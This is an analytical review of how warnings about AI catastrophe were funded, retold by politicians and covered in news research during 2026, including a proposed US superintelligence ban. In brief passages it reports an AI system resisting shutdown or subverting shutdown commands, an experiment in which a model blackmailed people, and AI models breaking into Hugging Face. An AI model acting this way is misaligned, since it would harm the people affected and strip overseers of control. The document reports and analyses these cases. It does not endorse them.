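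Ben Goertzel (2026), who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, presents a similar fact about Coxon as a scandal in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He describes Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who held his views before he worked at either company. If that's right, it corrects the popular version in which a programmer suddenly became frightened by his own work. It also makes Coxon more likely to be sincere, since he can't have adopted the belief to promote a company he hadn't yet joined.

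Goertzel thinks that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that Coxon's resignation was part of a media strategy. Both can be true, since an advocacy group that expects a catastrophe has more reason to hire a publicist than one that doesn't. Similarly, the maker of a very fast motorcycle may believe that it is dangerous and also notice that saying so increases sales.

Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is "highly convenient" for people who would rather not discuss the harm AI is already doing. This is easier to defend than a claim about what the executives are thinking. But many sincere beliefs are convenient, and this one also works against the companies by giving governments a reason to restrict them.

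### Do the warnings help companies escape regulation?

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the Berlin-based nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. Tobacco executives met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse and exaggerate future dangers, so that discrimination and deepfakes look minor and only the companies seem able to control what they have built.

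Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. Its officials were negotiating the AI Act, which the companies disliked, when the 2023 warnings appeared. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules American companies had drawn up. He writes that she later pushed to weaken the act.

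The Center for AI Safety published the statement, but he wrongly describes it as an open letter published "by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic". Altman and Amodei were only two of its hundreds of signatories, many of them professors with no AI company to protect. Von der Leyen herself attributed the words to developers, academics and experts. His argument relies heavily on this attribution shift, because a statement that two chief executives wrote in the middle of a negotiation would look much more like lobbying.

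Kayser-Bril has a stronger case about the pause letter of March 2023. He points out that none of the executives who signed it stopped developing AI, and Elon Musk founded a new AI company that year. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hadn't signed the letter, so they weren't breaking a promise by continuing to develop AI.

What companies did in private is better evidence for his theory. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to reduce the AI Act's demands on companies like itself, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. A year later OpenAI opposed a California bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. A company that warns of catastrophe and then opposes a bill meant to prevent it deserves suspicion, although it may have sincerely thought the bill was bad.

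The laws that followed fit the theory less well. In California, as Swoboda and colleagues note, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, which is not what we would expect if talk of future harms crowded out concern about present ones. In Europe, the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but the final Act added them. ChatGPT's success may explain that addition better than the warnings do, but either way the companies ended up with more obligations.

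Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives ever planned this together. He thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. He also says that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks, and Swoboda and colleagues say the same of tobacco and energy companies. Both sides therefore have to explain why AI executives warn of extinction instead. Kayser-Bril concludes that they have found a cleverer trick, but they may be behaving differently because they believe what they are saying.

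Other critics accuse the same people of the opposite. In *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, written for the conservative website Legal Insurrection, Stauffer (2026) noted that Coxon's warning coincided with a push for *new* regulation. Jones suspects companies of wanting rules so expensive that smaller rivals can't follow them. A company could want both weak rules for its current products and costly rules for newcomers. But a theory that fits strict laws, weak laws and no laws can't be tested by looking at which laws pass. A better test would be to find out what each company asked legislators to change in a single bill.

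### Is the coverage bought or coordinated?

Some of these warnings are certainly paid for. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on groups that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously. More recently, money has also gone to social media. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025, and its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in California supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their posts were about AI's effects on society.

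Money can buy a campaign group a much larger audience. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another channel to make had 1.6 million, about 200 times as many.

It is less clear that the money changes creators' opinions. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow, whose host, Hank Green, told the reporter that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The Frame Fellowship's condition was about the topic, and a video on job losses would have met it. But a campaign group doesn't need to change creators' minds if it can choose ones who already agree. A viewer who sees ten sponsored videos about AI risk may also think that people all over the internet have independently started to worry.

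Creators also have reasons to exaggerate that don't depend on donors, such as attracting more viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that his video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. He said it reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail from the research paper.

Some journalism has similar funding. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose backers have included Open Philanthropy, places fellows in newsrooms and says that donors have no control over their work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the philanthropy of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Freethink argues that reporters should tell readers who funds the groups behind a warning, which seems right. But someone would have to compare the fellows' stories with their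 colleagues' stories on the same subject to show that the fellowships slant the news.

The evidence that Coxon's resignation was coordinated is mostly about timing. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* notes that an exclusive in the Wall Street Journal ran alongside his thread, so he must have talked to the newspaper beforehand, as companies do when they launch a product. Goertzel can fairly point out that Coxon planned the announcement, but the timing doesn't show that somebody else wrote his statements or that the Journal agreed to print them unchecked.

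Planning doesn't explain the size of the audience either. The newsletter Obsolete, whose author is openly critical of OpenAI, joked in reply that if a fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image. That doesn't rule out planning, because a planned announcement can still spread by itself. More usefully, paddo noted that Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, a much more senior safety researcher, from OpenAI. The movement had donors and press contacts then too, so something else must have changed, perhaps the public mood after a summer of AI break-ins.

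### The money on the other side

Opponents of AI regulation have spent heavily as well. AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reported that Leading the Future, a political fund that supports or attacks election candidates, launched in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave it $25 million. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, is a party to the dispute.

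A sister organization, Build American AI, works on public opinion. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that a marketing agency acting for it was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Lorenz found out because the agency had offered her money too. Paying for a particular message is a more direct way to buy opinion than setting a rule about topics, as the Frame Fellowship did.

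Build American AI also paid a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics of the industry, according to a watchdog group whose findings Obsolete describes. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the site without its knowledge, and said it had ended the contract. PauseAI, which was one of the targets, goes further than the evidence in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* when it calls this a campaign "that appears to lead to OpenAI". OpenAI says it has given these groups no money and that Brockman donated in a personal capacity.

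Obsolete gives reasons to doubt that the separation is complete. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future, and the head of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, which OpenAI disputes. "OpenAI's president funds Leading the Future" is still safer than "OpenAI funds Leading the Future". Attributing an executive's act to the company is the same sort of mistake as attributing the extinction statement to two of its signatories.

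Political funds on both sides of the AI safety debate put money into the 2026 elections. Everything-PR cites a count by the publication Transformer, as of November 2, of $44.39 million from funds that favor AI safety and $27.90 million from their opponents. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center, so the count comes from an interested source, but campaign filings are public and others can check it. Anthropic, an AI company, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor regulation, so the two sides aren't simply industry and its critics. These figures cover money for elections and don't show how much either side spent on influencing the news.

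### What a proven motive would prove

If a reporter obtained an email in which an AI executive proposed talking about extinction to raise the share price, that would be an important story about the executive, but it would not show whether AI could cause extinction.

If the executive would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence of danger. A reader who raised their estimate of the risk from 5% to 10% because of the warning should return to 5%. The email would be no reason to go down to zero, because someone with a bad motive may still be right. A roofer who needs the work may be telling the truth when he says a roof is leaking.

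Motives matter most when a claim depends on trusting the speaker. Some of what Coxon reported about private fears at the labs rests only on his word, so it is reasonable to ask what he stood to gain. But readers can examine for themselves the argument that a capable system would resist being switched off, and its soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. Cigarette companies had a strong motive to deny that smoking causes lung cancer, but the proof that they were wrong came from studies of smokers.

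The same rule applies to reassurance. If a political fund pays for a video saying that the danger is imaginary, viewers have a reason to look for better evidence, but the payment alone is no reason to be afraid.

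## How politicians use the warnings

Politicians who cite a warning about AI usually want something done about it. They choose the part that suits their case, attach a remedy the original speaker may never have mentioned, and often say who is to blame. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since a politician who has long wanted a policy will naturally cite a warning that supports it. But listeners may think the original speaker asked for that policy.

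### The Senate hears about jobs

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee about regulating AI. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, said in his opening remarks that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was that AI would put millions of people out of work. He later read the sentence from Altman's 2015 blog post that calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on, on jobs", according to the rush transcript that Hendrix published as *Transcript* (2023).

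Blumenthal quoted the sentence correctly, including "probably", but misinterpreted it. Altman's post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, never mentions jobs. He wrote that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but were "unlikely to destroy every human in the universe". He also wrote that a machine would not have to be evil "to kill us all", because it might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that Altman told an interviewer in June 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He added that there would be great companies in the meantime, so he may have been half joking.

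Altman did not correct the senator. He answered at length about jobs, and so did Christina Montgomery of IBM. Gary Marcus, the third witness, then said he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Neither phrase made clear that the harm might be extinction. Altman still took that risk seriously, since two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about it.

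Reporters could quote this exchange accurately and still pass on the milder version. CNN (2023) quoted Altman telling Blumenthal, "There will be an impact on jobs." Readers could not tell from that answer that the question had started with a sentence about human extinction. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI* correctly attributed the worry about jobs to Blumenthal, but its title has "greatest fears" where the transcript of Altman's answer has "worst fears". CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* took its headline from Altman's vaguest phrase, "go quite wrong".

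Blumenthal at least said his reading was a guess and raised it with the man who had written the sentence. The mistake matters because job losses and extinction call for different laws. Retraining programs would help people who lose their jobs, but they wouldn't stop a machine from killing everyone.

### A correct quotation in Strasbourg

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted her source more faithfully. In her annual address to the European Parliament on September 13, 2023, she read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence in full, attributed it correctly and changed none of the six points.

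She then called for the EU to adopt its AI Act quickly, for the world to set up a panel of scientists like the one on climate change, and for European start-ups to train their models on public supercomputers. The statement includes no remedy, so she was free to suggest her own. But lending supercomputers to start-ups would speed up AI development, and a listener could easily have thought the people who signed the warning supported that proposal.

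Much of this program became policy. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December, and the EU opened its supercomputers to AI start-ups in 2024. The speech probably did not cause the act's extra duties for makers of the most powerful models, because the European Parliament had already voted for rules on such models in June 2023. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

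### Old remedies for a new warning

Jacob Coxon did not propose a law in his thread, which left politicians more room to propose their own, and several already had one in mind. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had failed to say what people should do about the danger. That was a little unfair, since Coxon had raised agreements between labs and a temporary ban on improving models.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by the following afternoon, Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", and Representative Don Beyer hoped that such warnings would persuade his colleagues to take "broad action on AI regulation". Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, cited the Anthropic researchers when he called for a pause in AI development. He had already campaigned for public ownership of AI and a tax on AI companies' stock, according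 to the Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers’ existential warning in call for AI pause*.

El-Sayed's pause is close to something Coxon suggested. Lieu's kill switch is not in the thread, though someone who fears losing control of AI might well want one. Senator Chris Murphy focused on blame, saying the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Coxon had accused them of gambling with people's lives, which means accepting a risk of disaster to get something else, whereas "death machine" makes killing sound like the purpose.

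Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, according to Fortune (2026). He also said he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks" with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's post with bringing the three senators together, which "a decade of hearings, forums, and vetoed bills" had not done. But Rozen reported for Reuters that Thune had discussed the subject with the agency in late July, the month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Coxon may have made the senators act sooner, but at least one of them was already interested.

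Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who usually votes with the Democrats, had started much earlier. In February he told the Senate that AI and robotics were transforming the world (Congressional Record, 2026). In March he proposed a halt to building data centers, and on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, he announced a bill to ban superintelligence. A claim that Coxon's warning led to Sanders's bill would therefore get the order wrong.

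The March proposal shows that a politician can quote executives carefully and still attach a remedy they did not ask for. In the press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office reported that Demis Hassabis would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and that Dario Amodei favored trying to slow down if other countries did too. But the draft bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction until the United States passed new safeguards, whatever other countries did.

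Sanders's staff were less careful in *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the same bill. Under the heading of warnings about "catastrophic consequences", they listed Elon Musk's remark that AI is like "summoning the demon" beside his prediction that robots will replace all jobs and "Working will be optional". The second remark is about employment and sounds more like a promise than a warning. The draft bill introduces its own list of warnings with "Congress finds that", which is standard wording, but the warnings are not findings of Congress unless it passes the bill.

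### The White House, Bannon and the "operative"

President Trump first responded by dismissing the subject. Hallas (2026) wrote on September 14, in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, that Trump had "largely waved aside AI concerns as fearmongering". David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, went further and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

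Some conservative commentators focused on the proposed remedy rather than the danger. The Daily Wire told readers that "the pitch is pretty clear" and that Coxon wanted governments to regulate AI at home and abroad. That is a reasonable account of what he said in interviews, but people who dislike his remedy still need to know whether the danger is real.

Not everyone on the right agreed with the White House. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, had signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he and Sanders had also both opposed data centers. Bannon took both positions before Coxon resigned, so he wasn't reacting to the resignation.

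"Orchestrated" may mean simply that Coxon planned his announcement, which he evidently did. The claim that he was a party operative is much stronger, and no public evidence supports it. Such evidence could be a payment from a party or campaign, a campaign job, or messages from campaign staff. Coxon's known employers over the previous three years were OpenAI and Anthropic. Calling him a party operative is also different from the accusation in the headline about Sacks, that the panic served "major players" in the industry.

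The timing probably made the claim easier to believe. Coxon resigned exactly eight weeks before the midterm elections, and two weeks later Sanders was urging politicians to campaign on the issue, saying "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026). But candidates can use a warning they didn't arrange, and one of the first senators to repeat this one was a Republican.

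### Agencies must say "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changes the name but not the legal definition. On the same day, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord concerns AI in general, but someone who knew the older meaning of the term would think it was about machines far more capable than people.

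Since 2021, federal law has defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. That definition includes spam filters, so an agency can now use "Super Intelligence" to refer to a spam filter, although researchers would not call one superintelligent.

Suppose an agency reports that Super Intelligence processes a third of its benefit claims, and a newspaper adds that some researchers say superintelligence could kill everyone. Both quotations would be accurate, but readers who put them together would conclude that the agency's system could kill everyone. Confusing the two could also make people complacent, because someone who hears that the government has used Super Intelligence safely for years may wonder why the researchers are so worried.

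In print, the capital letters and the space help show which meaning is intended, but listeners can't hear them, and headlines in all capitals hide the capitalization. The speaker and the date are better clues. The order applies to federal agencies, so senators, companies and scientists can still use the word in its older sense, and federal documents from before September 29 are unaffected. Researchers who count official mentions of superintelligence will need to allow for the change, because the count may jump in October 2026 even if no official has become more worried. Reporters can avoid the confusion by writing "AI, which the administration calls 'Super Intelligence'".

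### What Sanders and Casar would ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on September 3 but didn't publish the text until September 23, so for almost three weeks the public was debating it from a summary. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* and the AI-generated *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (OECD, 2026) both described the bill as already introduced when it was announced, although Sanders's office had called it "forthcoming".

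Retellings during those weeks both overstated and understated the bill. A post on X with 309,000 views said that "All AI development in the United States will be paused", but the summary's wording was "advanced AI development". The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, also omitted this limit. Sanders's own post on X, with 111,000 views, made the bill sound milder within the United States and more powerful abroad. He called for "an immediate global PAUSE" and said his legislation would "do just that", but an American law could pause only American development. For the rest of the world, the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements.

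Sanders also left the permanent ban on superintelligence out of the post. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called the post "a defensible subset of the bill". Marcus wanted a federal AI agency and was open to a temporary pause, but he opposed the bill because of the permanent ban.

How far that ban reaches depends on a few words, which differ from one description to the next.

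| Description | What the ban would cover |
|---|---|
| Press release, September 3 | Systems that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow governments, or have "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" |
| Sponsors' summary | Systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could disempower humanity |
| Associated Press, September 23 | Systems that exceed human cognitive ability, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
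| The bill, as Reason quotes it | Also any system with one "superintelligence precursor characteristic" |

The press release is *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The summary is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar. The news agency's version is *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

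"Match" sets a much lower threshold than superintelligence in the usual sense, which no one has shown to exist. Today's best models plausibly match people across a broad range of tasks, though people could argue about which humans and how many tasks count. The summary also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. Cappelletti wrote "exceeds", which made the ban sound narrower than the sponsors had made it sound.

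An earlier Senate bill uses similar words but defines superintelligence more narrowly. Blumenthal introduced it in 2025 with Josh Hawley, who had been the senior Republican at the Altman hearing. According to the summary in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, superintelligence works on its own for long stretches, equals or beats human thinking in *most* domains, and might be able to rewrite itself to escape human control. A system would have to meet all three conditions, whereas under the Sanders and Casar definition it would only have to match people across a broad range. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would also have the government assess such systems rather than ban them.

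### Would it criminalize today's AI?

The libertarian magazine Reason, which opposes the bill, bases the headline of *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) on the bill's "precursor" clause. That clause would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, and the first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

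When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, which is another of the six characteristics. If they are right, their bill would ban today's models. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and Reason points out that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

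A court would still have to judge the sponsors' claims about what a model can do. It would have to decide whether "automate" means doing all of the research or some of it, and what counts as "greatly". Reason cites an estimate by METR, the independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research, and concedes that people could debate whether this is enough.

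"Today's AI" is too broad for a headline, since the clause would cover the most capable models but not a spam filter or a route planner. In the article, Reason limits the claim to AI from "frontier labs", which the quoted wording supports. The rest of the headline, that the bill would punish today's AI "for what tomorrow's AI might do", fairly describes "could lead to". This is less strange than it sounds, because the law also forbids people to keep enriched uranium without a license, even if they have not built a bomb. Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

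On this point, the opponents' headline is closer to the bill than the supporters' summary. The summary describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause for other advanced AI, so someone who read only that would expect today's models to be legal again once a regulator had written its rules. But the precursor clause, as Reason quotes it, would keep a model illegal for as long as it could automate AI research. The summary hints at this by saying that the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". The press release hinted at it more plainly in its phrase about shutdown commands.

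Few news reports of the bill included such details, but some got the outline right. The subheading of Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) explains that the pause covers advanced AI and lasts until new safety rules are in place. The headline *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) omits "advanced", but the page description includes it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) introduced the bill as a firm limit on "one type of AI", which makes it sound too narrow because the pause applies to advanced AI more broadly.

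As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Asked how that would work, he pointed to the existing bill. According to Reason, that bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

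### Do the parties distort in different directions?

Rozen reported that Democrats led the calls for new AI rules in September and that a smaller number of Republicans joined them. This does not show whether either party misquotes the people it cites.

Politicians don't divide neatly by party in how they use the warnings. Blumenthal, a Democrat, turned a sentence about extinction into one about unemployment. Sanders overstated the evidence when he introduced his bill, saying, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity," although surveys of researchers show wide disagreement. Among Republicans, Cruz found the risk frightening, while Trump dismissed it.

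Partisan outlets look more predictable. The left-wing site Common Dreams emphasized the danger, ending the headline of *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) with a quotation that superintelligence "Could Kill Countless Numbers of People". The Patriot Post's headline focused on the senator's supposed motive, calling AI "a convenient excuse" for government control. But these are only two articles, and both come from sites where one would expect such views.

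The evidence here is a handful of statements that attracted attention because they were striking, which is too little to tell whether the parties distort AI warnings differently. Even if a larger collection showed a difference, party might not be the reason. Republicans held the White House in the autumn of 2026, and any government has an incentive to play down a danger it has not dealt with. To separate the effect of party from the effect of being in government, researchers would need to compare how both parties retold the same warnings under presidents of each party, using coders who did not know who was speaking.

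## What the coverage contains and what audiences take from it

Content analysis is a better guide to what people normally read about AI than famous retellings, such as those of Jacob Coxon's thread. Researchers collect thousands of articles, sort them into categories by fixed rules, and count the articles in each. Experiments and polls can then show some of what audiences take from the coverage.

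### How much of the news is about extinction

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) managed to download 42,853 English-language articles about AI that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported a negative effect of AI, summarize each effect in a sentence, and sort the summaries into categories. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries, and one article could count in several categories.

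| Category of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as hate speech and child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

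About one in fourteen of these articles, all of which were about AI's harms, mentioned an existential risk. The roughly 1,180 articles that mentioned one make up less than 3% of everything the researchers downloaded, so a reporter who wrote that "7% of AI news is about extinction" would be giving more than double the real share.

Existential risk was most prominent in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and least prominent in Africa. In North America the figure was 6.7%. Right-wing outlets mentioned it in 9.1% of their articles and left-wing outlets in 6.8%. Right-wing outlets in Oceania mentioned it in 23.1% of theirs, but the sample contained very few articles from those outlets.

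GPT-4o was not especially good at sorting the summaries. On 1,060 that two of the researchers had sorted by hand, it scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that the humans had found. Missed cases and false alarms can partly cancel out in the totals. Suppose GPT-4o flags 100 summaries as existential, 65 of them correctly, and those 65 are 70% of the true cases. There are then about 93 true cases, so the total of 100 is nearly right even though 35 of the flags are wrong.

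The sample also leaves out paywalled articles and everything not in English. It ends almost two years before Coxon resigned, and the share in September 2026 may have been much higher.

### One category, opposite fears

In their second study of the same period, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos compared 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time they used seven categories from a database of AI risks at MIT. GPT-4o sorted the articles much better than in the first study, scoring 0.90 against a hand-sorted sample of 300.

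Priorities differed between countries. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people appeared in 38.6% of the Australian articles and 31.1% of the American ones.

The category closest to extinction risk is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, far more than the 7% in the global study. But the category also includes unreliable chatbots, so the 20% can't be cited as the share of coverage about AI killing people.

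Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets reported on malicious misuse in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-wing outlets. The gap was wider for discrimination and toxic content, at 36.1% for right-wing outlets and 24.9% for left-wing outlets, but the two sides wrote about different things. Right-wing outlets complained that the government would "make AI woke" and that chatbots were unfair to conservatives, while left-wing outlets wrote about far-right propaganda and mortgage software that turned down applicants of color.

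Stories about AI safety differed in a similar way. The examples from left-wing outlets were about weak safeguards, such as ChatGPT lacking "a real moral compass", while those from right-wing outlets were about AI annihilating humankind or taking control of civilization. The researchers gave examples of this contrast but no counts. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-wing outlets, so a few prolific websites could account for much of the pattern.

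### More warnings after ChatGPT

Neither study shows whether coverage became more alarming over time. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. It analyzes the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI in 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India.

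The researchers used a program to label the "semantic frames" in every sentence, then checked which frames had become more common. A frame is a standard situation that a word brings to mind, with roles for the people and things involved. "Warn", for example, brings to mind a speaker and something to be warned about.

The share of "warning" frames roughly tripled. The proportion of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose less, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other put the figures at 31% and 67.5%. In the remaining sentences, AI was either used to protect people from a danger or had no clear role.

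Some of this growth came from specific problems such as fraud and cheating in exams. But sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled in frequency, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. When a report mentions "the risks of AI" without naming any, its audience has to guess whether the risk is a faked essay or human extinction.

Ryazanov and colleagues' study period ended on May 31, 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so the statement can't have caused most of the increase. The researchers don't claim that ChatGPT caused it either. In the abstract, they exaggerated one finding by writing that media attention "rose tenfold". Their article counts rose from an average of 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold.

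### Uncritical coverage can be alarming too

Other research has found that AI coverage is mostly positive. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, reviews this work. In a 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later review of 30 studies from various countries found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic story.

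Most of that evidence predates ChatGPT, so part of the disagreement with Ryazanov and colleagues comes from studying different periods. But coverage can also be both industry-led and frightening, because some of the people issuing the warnings run AI companies. Nielsen complains that reporters take claims about what AI "might be able to do in the future" at face value. This applies equally to a journalist who prints a chief executive's sales forecast without asking where it came from and to one who does the same with his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

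Uncritical reporting can still be faithful to its source. None of these researchers compared the articles with their sources, so they measured emphasis rather than accuracy. If every outlet in the sample had changed "could" to "will", the share of articles about existential risk would still have been 7%. GPT-4o might also have removed some qualifiers, because it classified its own one-sentence summaries of the articles rather than the original text. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare each AI story with the document it describes, as others have done for health news.

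### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics of extinction warnings often say these warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They tested it in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people, and published their hypotheses and plans in advance.

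| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 1, 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| Study 2 | May 21, 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| Study 3 | June 13, 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

The researchers assigned people to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

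Participants then rated capability, likelihood and impact. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was the chance of the problem happening within ten years, and "impact" was how much it would matter if it did. The capability question has the same flaw as the headlines that gave a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone, because it mixes what AI can do with what will happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed a problem with the question after Study 1 and added the other two.

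The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating, compared with the control group. The last column is the adjusted p-value. An ordinary p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and about three would pass that threshold by luck even if none were true, so they corrected for the number of tests.

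| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3, from 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
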